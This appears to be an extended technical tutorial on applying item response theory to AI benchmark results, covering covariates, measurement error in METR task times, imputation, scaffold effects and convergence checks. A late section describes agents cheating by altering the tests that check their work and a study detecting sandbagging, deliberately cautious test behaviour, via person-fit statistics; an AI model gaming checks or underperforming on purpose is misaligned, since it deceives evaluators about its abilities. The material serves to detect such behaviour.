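The minimum standard error is higher if the items come in groups with similar hidden difficulty. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and Nguyen and Fithian split each residual into a part shared by the family and a part specific to the task. Suppose the residual variance of 2.25 is 1.0 from the family and 1.25 from the task, and each set of 50 has ten families of five tasks. The standard error of the gap then cannot fall below 0.50, because ten families provide less variety than 50 unrelated tasks.

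Better covariates lower the minimum by reducing τ, but their contribution is limited. Mislevy and colleagues observe that enough answers can make a comparison between tests as accurate as we like, whereas the accuracy from covariates depends on how closely they relate to difficulty. They studied a reading test for prospective teachers and treated 39 of its items as new. Covariates rated by two test developers explained 24% of the variance in difficulty. Without anyone else's answers to the new items, the test would have needed 58 items to measure a person as precisely as 39 items of known difficulty.

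In the reading test, treating the predicted difficulties as if they were exact made the variance of people's ability estimates look about a third smaller than it was. Mislevy and colleagues then combined the covariates with answers from 250 other people, and the ability estimates became almost as good as those based on about 5,000 people per test. Evaluators can do the same by running both sets of items on other AI models.

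### Covariates that contain errors

An item residual can represent difficulty that a covariate misses, but errors in the covariate also make its weight too small. For human completion times, METR puts the standard deviation of these errors, in natural logarithms, at 0.78 for a single timed attempt and 1.05 for an expert's estimate, or 1.1 and 1.5 doublings of time. The errors are large enough that, according to METR (2026), using the arithmetic mean of the attempts instead of the geometric mean would have raised the averages by about 25%.

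Suppose each doubling of a task's true time adds 0.6 to its difficulty. The weight that the regression finds is roughly:

apparent weight = true weight × (variance of true times) / (variance of true times + variance of errors)

If the true times within each AI model's set have a standard deviation of two doublings, the results are:

| Source of each time | Error, in doublings | Share of the weight that remains | Apparent weight |
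|---|---|---|---|
| Four timed attempts | 0.56 | 93% | 0.56 |
| One timed attempt | 1.1 | 76% | 0.46 |
| Expert's estimate | 1.5 | 64% | 0.38 |

The smaller weight is harmless if the evaluator assigned the items at random and all the times come from the same kind of source. In that case, it is the best weight for predicting difficulty from an unreliable record, and the item residuals account for the rest. But suppose D's tasks truly take four times as long as C's on average, a difference of two doublings. The errors in individual times mostly cancel in these averages, so the correct adjustment is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. With expert estimates, the regression adjusts by only 2 × 0.38 = 0.76, so it underestimates D's ability relative to C's by 0.44. Adding more tasks of the same kind does not reduce this error.

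A measurement-error regression corrects this by treating the true time as unknown and adding an equation for how the record arose:

recorded log time = true log time + error, with error ~ N(0, s²/k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the error in one attempt, and k is the number of attempts averaged. Difficulty then depends on the true time, not the recorded one. The evaluator must estimate s separately, usually by timing some tasks more than once. The evaluator cannot estimate it from the AI models' answers, because a task that is unexpectedly hard may have either a wrong recorded time or a large residual.

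A simpler version replaces each recorded time with the best guess at the true time. Suppose tasks in a set typically take one hour and an expert estimates that one of them takes 16 hours, which is four doublings longer. Since 64% of the variation in such estimates reflects differences in true time, the best guess is 0.64 × 4 = 2.56 doublings, or just under six hours. If 16 hours were the average of four timed attempts, the best guess would be 13 hours. This version gives more weight to reliable times, which matters when a benchmark mixes estimates with timed attempts, as METR's does.

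METR has also tried a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added further random error to the task times, refitted its curves to 200 altered data sets at each level of error, and measured how AI models' time horizons changed. It then extended the trend backwards to estimate the result with no error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference for AI models before Claude Opus 4.5. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates, so the errors inflate the horizons of the strongest AI models.

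The choice of curve mattered less after the correction. The horizon estimated by a regression with one slope for all AI models changed by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. But the extrapolation is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error to the times as they already contained, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. METR could not rule out a true correction anywhere from zero to 60% for leading AI models.

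SIMEX also depends on the assumed shape of the errors. METR assumed that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Korenblit, a data science student who modelled the individual times in METR's data, found that a distribution with more extreme values fits them better. If so, most times are more accurate than the standard deviation would imply, and a few are badly wrong. Shrinking all the times by the same proportion would then overcorrect the accurate ones and undercorrect the few that are badly wrong.

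### Missing covariates

Some tasks have no human completion time because nobody attempted them or nobody who attempted them succeeded. Leaving these tasks out would remove some of the hardest ones, and giving them the average time would make them look easier than they are. METR instead uses expert estimates, which is a form of imputation (filling in a missing value from related information).

The main danger of imputation is treating a guess as a measurement. Suppose a task's other covariates suggest that it would take a person eight hours, with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. To represent this uncertainty, multiple imputation draws several plausible times, such as 2, 5, 8, 15 and 24 hours. The evaluator does this for every missing time, fits the regression to each of the five completed tables, and combines the results.

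If the five regressions estimate the ability gap between two AI models at 0.42, 0.50, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.72, the combined estimate is their average, 0.56. Its variance is the sum of two parts. The first is the variance within each regression, which is 0.20², or 0.04, if each has a standard error of 0.20. The second is the variance among the five estimates, 0.013, multiplied by 1 + 1/5 because there are only five. The total is about 0.056, so the standard error is 0.24. Using only the eight-hour guess would have given a standard error of 0.20.

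The evaluator can get a similar result by giving the item a larger residual variance. With a weight of 0.6 per doubling, uncertainty of 1.5 doublings in the item's time adds (0.6 × 1.5)² = 0.81 to the variance of its predicted difficulty. If the residual variance is 1 for items with known times, it is 1.81 for this one. Answers from five AI models then get 69% of the weight instead of 56%, because the prediction is less certain.

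*BRIDGE* infers human times from AI models' answers. These estimates could also fill in missing times, since the difficulties they are derived from are closely related to human time on METR's tasks (an R² of 0.81). But they should not serve as covariates in a regression on the same answers, because that would count the answers twice. Estimating the missing times together with abilities and difficulties in a single regression avoids this by using each answer once.

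### When hidden difficulty decides who gets which item

All these methods assume that, among items with the same recorded covariates, neither AI model gets harder ones except by chance. This can fail. Truong and colleagues give the example of hospitals that cannot share patient data, so AI models tested at different hospitals face different cases. They also mention security testing, where testers often adapt the difficulty of their attacks to the AI model.

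Suppose C and D answer separate sets of items with the same recorded covariates, but D's items are harder by d, on average, for reasons that nobody recorded. We can write the residual of each of D's items as d + eᵢ, where eᵢ averages zero. D's log-odds of success are then:

μ + a_D − (covariates' part + d + eᵢ) = μ + (a_D − d) − (covariates' part + eᵢ)

On the left-hand side, D has ability a_D and its items have hidden difficulty d. On the right-hand side, D's ability is lower by d and its items have no hidden difficulty on average. Any set of answers is as probable in one situation as in the other, so we cannot tell from the answers which is true. The regression assumes that residuals average zero in both sets, which amounts to choosing the right-hand side. It therefore underestimates D's lead over C by d.

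Adding more items makes the mistaken estimate look more certain without correcting it. The table shows the expected results if C and D are equally able, d is 0.5, τ is 1.5 and each AI model attempts each of its items once.

| Items per AI model | Expected estimate of D's lead | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.5 | −1.6 to 0.6 |
| 500 | −0.5 | −0.85 to −0.15 |
| 5,000 | −0.5 | −0.61 to −0.39 |

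With 50 items, the interval is wide enough to include the true gap of zero, but with 500 items the regression wrongly indicates that C is better.

Partial pooling does not remove the error either. Pooling the abilities shrinks the true gap and the error by the same proportion. With 500 items and abilities that have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated gap shrinks by only about 2%, from −0.50 to −0.49. Pooling the item residuals doesn't help because it assumes that they all come from the same normal distribution. Under that assumption, the average residuals of two sets of 500 items would rarely differ by more than 0.19. A hidden difference of 0.5 would be almost impossible, so the regression attributes it to ability.

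#### Anchor items and random assignment

Anchor items, which both C and D have answered, help little if the regression still assumes that residuals average zero in both separate sets. Suppose there are 20 anchor items and 500 separate items for each AI model. The anchors alone would give an expected gap of zero with a standard error of 0.75, and the separate items would give −0.5 with a standard error of 0.18. The regression weights the two estimates by precision, so the anchors get about 5% of the weight and the combined estimate is −0.47.

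Giving each separate set its own average residual, with no assumption about its size, removes the bias. The regression then estimates the ability gap from the anchors alone, so the standard error is 0.75 however many separate items there are. Ten independent attempts at each anchor would reduce it to 0.24.

Other AI models that have answered items from both sets can also link them. Kang required at least three systems to have results on every simulated item, so that overlap between systems could reveal the items' difficulty. Mislevy and colleagues note that two tests can also be linked by giving them to representative samples of the same population. This doesn't help compare two particular AI models, because it assumes that the two groups of test-takers are equally able.

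If the evaluator can choose which items each AI model gets, assigning them at random is a simple protection. d then varies only by chance, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ × √(2/n), though the two sets can still differ in difficulty. This standard deviation is the minimum standard error given earlier, 0.30 for two sets of 50 items with a τ of 1.5. It shrinks as the sets grow, and a regression with item residuals includes it in the reported interval. The evaluator can reduce it further by pairing items with similar covariates and randomly giving one item from each pair to each AI model.

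#### Sensitivity analysis

Sometimes the results already exist and the AI models have no items in common. The evaluator can then calculate how the conclusion would change for different values of d. Since the regression underestimates D's lead by d, the correction is simple:

corrected lead = estimated lead + d

Suppose the regression puts D ahead by 0.8, with a standard error of 0.2.

| Hidden difficulty of D's items relative to C's, d | Corrected lead | 95% interval |
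|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.7 |

D's lead is no longer clear if its items were easier than recorded by more than about 0.4, and it disappears if they were easier by 0.8. To judge whether this is plausible, the evaluator can convert these figures into human time. With METR's average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of human time, a difference of 0.4 is equivalent to D's tasks taking people about 38% less time than recorded, and a difference of 0.8 to about 60% less. Errors of the first size are quite possible if different people timed the two sets, or if one set has clearer instructions.

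The evaluator can also give d a probability distribution. If it is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of D's lead rises from 0.2 to √(0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.54, and the 95% interval becomes −0.3 to 1.9. More answers from C and D on their own items would reduce only the 0.2. The evaluator has to base the 0.5 on information from outside the data, for example how much similar benchmarks have differed in average difficulty when the same AI models took both.

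## When AI models differ in which items they find hard

A single ability number depends on the assumption that items have the same order of difficulty for all AI models. The Rasch model also assumes that one AI model's lead over another is the same on every item.

Suppose that AI models E and F answer the same maths and coding items, and each has a strength that the other lacks.

| AI model | Maths | Coding | Total if 80% of items are maths | Total if 20% of items are maths |
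|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
| F | 60% | 65% | 61% | 64% |

E leads by 0.98 in log-odds on maths and trails by 0.62 on coding, so it has the higher total score whenever more than 43% of the items are maths. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, B was better on both kinds of item, and adjusting for the mix showed this. Here each AI model is better on one topic, so no adjustment can determine which is better overall, even though both have answered every item. The evaluator has to choose a mix that matches the intended use or report the two topics separately.

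### Item discrimination

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* uses the simplest extension of the Rasch model, a regression that multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by the item's discrimination. Which of two items is harder can then depend on the AI model's ability. Suppose item 1 has a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0, and item 2 has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. Item 2 is harder for AI models with an ability below 2/3, and item 1 is harder for those with an ability above 2/3.

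| Ability of the AI model | Chance on item 1 | Chance on item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 5% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% |

Item 2 is harder for the weaker AI model, and item 1 is harder for the stronger one. But the stronger model still does better on both items, as it would on any item, so discrimination cannot describe E and F.

Estimating discrimination requires answers from many AI models. If an item happens to separate the strong AI models from the weak ones perfectly, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured this effect by splitting its AI models into two halves and finding the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half. On AdvBench, a test of whether AI models refuse harmful requests, those items kept 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half. Priors that pull in extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

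Asking the same AI models the same questions again does not solve the problem. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeating questions reduces the noise in each model's answers, but the precision of the item estimates depends mainly on how many different models took the test.

The benefit for ranking can also be small. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) estimated the abilities of coding agents with and without discrimination. The regression with discrimination fitted better, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995.

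### A slope for each AI model

The next extension lets a covariate affect some AI models more than others, as with the distance slopes for footballers:

log-odds of success = μ + aₘ − (w + vₘ) × xᵢ − rᵢ, with vₘ ~ N(0, ω²)

Here w is the covariate's usual weight, and vₘ is AI model m's weight minus w. If x is 1 for coding items and 0 for maths items, this regression can describe E and F, because F has a lower vₘ than E.

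Estimating an AI model's slope requires enough items, spread over a range of covariate values. If the covariate is measured in standard deviations and the AI model has about an even chance of success on each item, the standard error of the slope is roughly 2/√n, where n is the number of items. This gives 0.09 for 500 items and 0.52 for 15 agent tasks.

Fitting a separate slope for each AI model can make AI models appear to differ when they don't. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) studied the answers of 1,000 AI models to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They scored each question for the depth of reasoning it seemed to require, then fitted a slope for each AI model to estimate how its success on science and maths questions changed with depth. The slopes had a correlation of −0.77 with ability, as if success fell more steeply with depth for stronger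 AI models. But when Paquin and Jain simulated answers with no such tendency, the correlation was −0.90.

The cause is guessing, because a guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which keeps the accuracy of weak AI models from falling far. Suppose requiring deeper reasoning lowers every AI model's log-odds of knowing the answer by the same 1.06.

| AI model | Knows the answer, shallow then deep questions | Answers correctly, including guesses | Apparent fall in log-odds |
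|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20%, then 8% | 40%, then 31% | 0.39 |
| Strong | 90%, then 75.8% | 92.5%, then 81.8% | 1.01 |

Paquin and Jain then added the 25% floor to the regression and estimated the slopes together with the abilities. Each additional standard deviation of depth lowered the log-odds by 0.30 for an AI model of average ability and by 0.39 for one whose ability was 1 higher. Stronger AI models lose slightly more on deep questions, but the difference is far smaller than the first correlation suggests.

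### Several abilities

An evaluator can also give each AI model a separate ability for each subject:

log-odds of a right answer = discrimination × (ability in the item's subject − difficulty)

If items require more than one skill, the regression can use a weighted sum of abilities instead of a single ability. The evaluator then either estimates the weights or supplies a table showing which skills each item needs. *Beyond Scores* (2026) uses such a table to estimate 35 mathematical abilities for each of 41 AI models.

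The regression now needs enough items in every subject. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed the answers of 4,272 AI models to 13,232 MMLU items. The smallest of their 56 subjects has 91 items, so an ability based on that subject alone has a standard error of at least 0.21. Xie and colleagues reduced such errors through partial pooling across subjects, which pulls each AI model's subject abilities towards an overall ability. This works because AI models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others. The correlations between subject scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.99, with a median of 0.92. But about 98% of the AI models were community-made variants of a small set of closely related systems, so unrelated AI models might differ more.

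Paquin and Jain estimated two abilities for each AI model, one for science and maths subjects and one for everything else, and found a correlation of 0.965 between them. If both abilities have a standard deviation of 1, an AI model's two abilities still typically differ by about 0.26, which is enough to reverse the order of AI models that are close in ability. Of the 50 AI models with the highest total scores, only 39 were in the top 50 for science and maths. But ranking the AI models on randomly chosen groups of subjects of the same size displaced just as many, so this does not show that science and maths need a special ability.

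Safety benchmarks provide a clearer case against summarizing an AI model's ability with a single number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that one underlying ability explained 47% of the variance in 134 AI models' results on eight benchmarks, while three abilities explained 77%. The researchers labeled these three abilities "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". AI models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging a model's scores on the two benchmarks would hide this trade-off.

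Researchers disagree about how many abilities AI models have. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that one may be enough, because language models all learn mainly by predicting internet text. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies, one that settled on two abilities and another that settled on three using only 29 AI models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) tried every number from one to twelve and presents a version with four. These studies used different AI models and benchmarks, and both affect the answer. For example, if every AI model in a sample improves at maths and coding together, the data cannot separate the two skills.

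### A map of AI models and items

Subject abilities are useful only if the evaluator's subjects match the real differences between AI models. A latent space item response model, or LSIRM, does not need subjects. It places every AI model and every item on a map and lowers the chance of success as the distance between them grows. Jeon, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions*, developed it for school tests:

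log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty − γ × distance

If γ is zero, this is the Rasch model. With γ set to 1, the map can reproduce the results of E and F. Suppose both have an ability of 2 and all items have a difficulty of 0. If E is 0.6 from the maths items and 2.0 from the coding items, it has an 80% chance of success on a maths item and a 50% chance on a coding item. If F is 1.6 from the maths items and 1.4 from the coding items, its chances are 60% on maths and 65% on coding.

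The map needs a lot of data because each AI model and each item has two coordinates to estimate. In November 2026, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* applied the method to 1,348 AI models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. This meant estimating about 14,000 extra coordinates from 7.8 million answers.

The items on the map often grouped by their correct answer. One task asks whether a set of walking directions leads back to the start. Its 250 items formed two clusters, one of the 145 items whose answer is "No" and one of the 105 whose answer is "Yes". On another yes-or-no task, an AI model called BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the opposite. The records don't include the AI models' answers, but we would expect these results if BgGPT always said "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always said "No".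 Items can therefore appear to require different skills only because some AI models favor one answer.

The researchers then added an effect for how well each AI model does on items with a given correct answer, so they could calculate scores with and without the habit. The table compares a variant of Phi-3-mini, which got 3,253 items right, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which got 3,239.

| | Phi | DeepSeek |
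|---|---|---|
| Ability | −0.62 | 3.89 |
| Average effect of distance | −2.71 | −4.81 |
| Average effect of the correct answer | 0.84 | −1.30 |
| Total | −2.49 | −2.22 |
| Rank by total | 396 | 344 |
| Rank without the effect of the correct answer | 814 | 97 |

The ability term alone would be a misleading summary. DeepSeek leads by 4.5 on that term, but its greater distance from the items and its lower answer effect each subtract about 2.1, so its total is less than 0.3 higher. Leaving out the answer effect does not necessarily make the ranks fairer. In a separate test of 18 AI models, the researchers scored answers once by option label, such as "A", and once by the text of the option. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Removing each AI model's estimated label effects from the label-based ranking lowered the correlation to 0.90, when it might have been expected to raise it.

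Adding the map to a regression that already included tasks and correct answers improved predictions for a sample of 100 AI models, reducing the log loss on held-out answers from 0.354 to 0.332. In football, player-specific slopes improved log loss by only 0.00001. The gain was larger for AI models partly because each one answered thousands of items. It may also have been larger because the leaderboard contains many near-copies, whose answers help to predict one another.

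### The same item in two languages

Language can also change which items an AI model finds hard. If an AI model answers the same item in Greek and in English, and translation does not change the item's difficulty, the difficulty cancels:

(ability in Greek − difficulty) − (ability in English − difficulty) = ability in Greek − ability in English

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, used this design to study whether asking AI models about a culture in its own language improves their access to knowledge about it. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages other than English, using one set of questions that required local knowledge and another that did not. The second set measures how much better the models handle English in general, and subtracting that gap leaves the effect of language on access to local knowledge.

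In Chinese, the average AI model's ability was 0.44 lower than in English on general questions but 0.48 higher on questions about China. The estimated advantage of Chinese for local knowledge is therefore 0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92. Zhang and colleagues found a positive advantage in 98% of the combinations of AI model and language they examined, including many where the AI model got more local questions right in English.

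Translation probably changes the difficulty of individual items. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, estimated difficulties separately in each language from the answers of about 100 AI models. They used the items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors, then tested whether the other items were harder or easier than in English. On average across languages, difficulty had shifted significantly for 48% of the items in a maths benchmark and 32% of those in a translated version of MMLU. In Swahili, it had shifted for 69% of the MMLU items.

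Shifts in item difficulty that go in both directions largely cancel over hundreds of items, but a shift in one direction does not. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the general questions were originally in English and the local questions in the local language. If translation makes a question harder by 0.3, it lowers the estimates of local-language ability on general questions and English ability on local questions. Together, these errors raise the estimated advantage by 0.6. The average advantage for groups of languages with similar resources was between 0.68 and 0.95, so an error of this size would account for most of it. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check the English translations and kept only the good ones, which should make the error smaller. General questions first written in the local language would test for this error directly.

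### What the AI model's own ability includes

An estimate of an AI model's ability applies to particular conditions, such as the language, the answer format and the tools provided. A model's ability in Greek can differ from its ability in English, and both are equally real. Takayama and Shimizu found systematic shifts in AI models' abilities on MMLU between two leaderboards that test the models differently. Whether a habit of answering "Yes" counts as part of ability depends on the purpose of the evaluation. It counts if users will ask the same kind of yes-or-no question, but not if the evaluator wants to measure reasoning.

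For agents, the largest question is how much credit belongs to the scaffold. Bulut's study, also from November 2026, separates the two with this regression:

log-odds of success = μ + AI model's effect + scaffold's effect + pair's effect − task's difficulty

The first three effects are random effects, each drawn from its own bell curve. The pair's effect covers what the AI model and the scaffold do not explain separately. The part of a task's difficulty that covariates do not predict is also random. Bulut fitted the regression to public results from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified (500 programming tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks that agents complete in a computer terminal). Each run is one submission of an AI model in a scaffold.

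| Results | Share of ability variance: AI model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 overlapping runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 AI models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one scaffold. If an AI model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the results are not enough to separate their effects, and the bell curves determine the split. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the overlapping runs, in which every AI model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two AI models. This left only ten AI models and ten scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, so the 95% interval for the AI model's share was still wide, from 54% to 93%.

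These shares also depend on which AI models the evaluator compares. In the 35 overlapping runs, the variances were 5.11 for AI models, 0.85 for scaffolds and 0.31 for pairs. If the AI models were closer in ability, with a variance of 0.5, their share would be only 30%. This may help explain why Hardy and colleagues found some rankings of AI models on agent benchmarks so unreliable.

Bulut also tested additivity, the assumption that a scaffold adds the same log-odds to every AI model. The regression fit much worse without an effect specific to each pair of model and scaffold. The test statistic was 185 for the overlapping SWE-bench runs and 181 for the overlapping Terminal-Bench runs, and a value of about 4 would have been significant. For example, a scaffold made by EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result (53%) but gave GPT-4o one of its worst (26%, compared with 38% to 39% with two other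 scaffolds).

The test does not prove that particular scaffolds suit particular AI models. Most pairs have only one run, so a pair's effect includes anything else that varied between runs, such as the scaffold's version or the number of attempts allowed. Repeated submissions with the same model and scaffold labels differed more than luck on the tasks would explain. Errors in the data can also inflate the effect. Two runs had faulty files that marked most or all of their tasks as failures, and including them would have raised the pair variance on SWE-bench Verified from 0.29 to 1.67.

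The departure from additivity is small enough for prediction. For Terminal-Bench runs whose AI model and scaffold had both appeared in other runs, the regression predicted the success rate with an average error of 4.1 percentage points. Averaging the same AI model's other runs did almost as well, with an error of 4.9 points. To compare AI models, an evaluator should run them all in one reference scaffold.

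### Memorised items and cheating

An AI model that saw an item's answer during training can get it right however hard it is. If p is the AI model's usual chance of success and k is the share of items it has memorised, its expected score is:

k + (1 − k) × p

An AI model that would otherwise get half the items right scores 55% if it has memorised a tenth of them, which raises its estimated ability by 0.20. If every AI model has memorised the same items, the regression mostly treats those items as easy, and the comparison changes little. If only one AI model has memorised them, the regression attributes the extra correct answers to its ability.

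Cheating has a similar effect. An agent might pass a programming task by altering the tests that check its work. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, cheats on 10 and honestly solves 50 of the other 90.

| Treatment of the 10 tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% |
| Leave them out | 56% |
| Count them as failures | 50% |

Leaving out the tasks on which the agent cheated overstates its ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve. Counting them as failures understates its ability if it could have solved some honestly. To measure what the agent can do without cheating, an evaluator could repair the tests and run those tasks again.

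Memorised items and cheating can leave traces in the answer residuals, the differences between each outcome (1 or 0) and its predicted chance. Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance on each of 50 easy items and a 20% chance on each of 50 hard ones. We would expect it to get 40 easy items and 10 hard ones right. If it gets 35 easy ones and 15 hard ones right instead, its total is still 50, so its ability estimate under the Rasch model is the same. But the pattern is less likely. A person-fit statistic measures how unlikely by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the answers, then comparing the sum with its expected value:

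person fit = (sum of log-probabilities − expected sum) / standard deviation of the sum

For this AI model, the result is (−63.9 + 50.0)/5.5 = −2.5, which would be unusual by chance.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this statistic on sandbagging, which means deliberately misrepresenting one's behaviour in a test, by instructing AI models to be as cautious as possible on either all or some HarmBench items. With the threshold set to flag 10% of normal AI models, the statistic flagged at least 90% of the runs with selective caution but only 35% of those with caution throughout. Comparing each AI model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs that were cautious throughout. Similarly, person fit might detect an AI model that has memorised some of the hard items, but one that has memorised nearly everything would look more able.

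A more direct approach is to compare older items with new ones. The evaluator can add a slope specific to each AI model for items that were public before its training ended:

log-odds of success = μ + aₘ + kₘ × (1 if the item was public, otherwise 0) − difficulty

Suppose AI model G gets 70% of 250 public items right and 55% of 250 new ones, while the other AI models average 60% and 58%. From public to new items, G's log-odds of a correct answer fall by 0.65 and theirs by 0.08, so G's excess on the public items is about 0.56, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. If the other AI models have also memorised some public items, the excess measures only how much more G benefits from memorisation than they do.

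An evaluator cannot tell from residuals alone why an AI model does better or worse than predicted on a topic. A model that is good at chemistry and one that has memorised chemistry questions will both do better than predicted on chemistry, so telling them apart requires a further test.

| Where the AI model does better than predicted | Possible cause | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Items published before its training ended | Memorised answers | New items of the same kind |
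| Tasks with weak automatic checks | Cheating | Reading the record of each attempt |
| Items whose correct answer is "Yes" | A habit of answering "Yes" | Reworded questions whose correct answer is "No" |
| Items on one topic | Skill in that topic, or memorised answers | New items on that topic |

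## Checking the estimates and reporting them

Software prints abilities, difficulties and intervals for almost any table of results, even one that cannot support them. An evaluator should therefore check, in this order, that the fit has converged, that the regression can recover known abilities, that it predicts results left out of the fit, and that the conclusion holds under other reasonable analysis choices.

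### Convergence

To fit a Bayesian regression, software usually runs several chains. Each chain starts from different values and moves step by step through possible sets of abilities and difficulties, visiting the more plausible sets more often. If the chains settle in different places, the software has not found the answer. The usual measure of disagreement is R-hat, which is roughly:

R-hat = √(1 + variance of the chains' averages / variance within a chain)

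Suppose the draws of an AI model's ability have a standard deviation of 0.20 within each of four chains, and the chains' averages are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The variance between the averages is 0.0067 and the variance within each chain is 0.04, so R-hat is 1.08. *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression* (2026), a study of software for environmental health research, flags any value above 1.01. Averages of 0.47, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.53 would give an R-hat of about 1.007, which is below that threshold.

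Neighbouring sets in a chain resemble each other, so 4,000 sets may carry only as much information as 400 independent ones. This smaller number is the effective sample size, and the same study flags values below 400. The software may also report divergent transitions, steps where its numerical approximation broke down. These often occur where σ is close to zero, and mean the chains may have missed plausible values there. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied all three checks to 25 benchmarks whose tables of results they had already found informative and consistent enough to fit, and all 25 passed.

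Programs that search for a single best-fitting set of values have no chains, but an evaluator can repeat the search from different starting values. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, ran 50 searches for each of several ways of choosing those values. On five of six benchmarks, the ability estimates correlated at 0.99 or more. On the sixth, a reasoning benchmark called MuSR, some of the average correlations were only 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Two searches out of 50 that ranked the AI models nearly in reverse would produce those figures. Qu and colleagues call the method stable, but an evaluator who ran only one search could have gotten a poor result.

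Implausible estimates are another warning sign. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 AI models and tried a regression with a discrimination for each item. The software failed to converge, and the ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. These estimates imply that, on an item of average discrimination, the best AI model's odds of success were about 70 million times the worst's. The ranking still had a correlation of 0.986 with the benchmark's own, so checking only the ranking would have missed the failure. A Rasch model fitted to the same data did converge.

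Paquin and Jain rejected one of their own MMLU regressions on similar grounds. Its item residuals were supposed to be one part of the item difficulties, but their standard deviation was 4.93, more than twice that of the difficulties themselves. Running the software for longer reversed the sign of two of the nine effects that Paquin and Jain wanted to measure.

### Recovering known abilities

Chains can also agree on a wrong answer. A recovery simulation tests for this with artificial results whose true abilities the evaluator knows. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes the steps:

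1. Fit the regression to the real results.
2. From the fitted values, calculate each AI model's chance of success on each item.
3. Draw a right or wrong answer at random from each chance.
4. Fit the regression to these simulated answers, and compare the new estimates with the values that generated them.

The evaluator should repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, each time leaving the same cells blank as in the real table. The paper rescales the new estimates to the mean and standard deviation of the old ones before comparing the two sets. Rescaling is harmless for checking a ranking, but it would hide the error if the regression shrank every gap by a third. An evaluator who plans to report gaps should therefore compare the estimates without rescaling.

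The simulation can also show whether the intervals are wide enough. Bulut simulated 160 leaderboards, each with 15 AI models and six scaffolds. The estimated abilities of the agents that had results correlated at 0.99 with the true ones, but for pairs of AI model and scaffold with no results, the 95% intervals contained the true ability only 82% to 92% of the time. Bulut attributes this to having only six scaffolds, which made the uncertainty in their effects look too small. Intervals that contain the true ability 82% of the time would have to be nearly 50% wider to reach 95%.

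Simulated tables can limit false alarms too. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) looked for HarmBench items on which one developer's AI models did better or worse than equally able models from another. A conventional 5% test on each of the 398 items would flag about 20 by chance. The study therefore simulated 5,000 tables in which no item favoured either developer, and set its threshold from the largest differences in them.

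### Why more items and more AI models help differently

An AI model's ability estimate draws on every item it answers, whereas an item's difficulty estimate draws on every AI model that answers it. Adding 1,000 items to a benchmark gives each AI model 1,000 more answers but gives the old items none. If each answer carries information of 0.2, the standard errors without pooling are roughly:

| Size of the table | Standard error of an ability | Standard error of a difficulty |
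|---|---|---|
| 15 AI models, 500 items | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 15 AI models, 5,000 items | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 150 AI models, 500 items | 0.10 | 0.18 |

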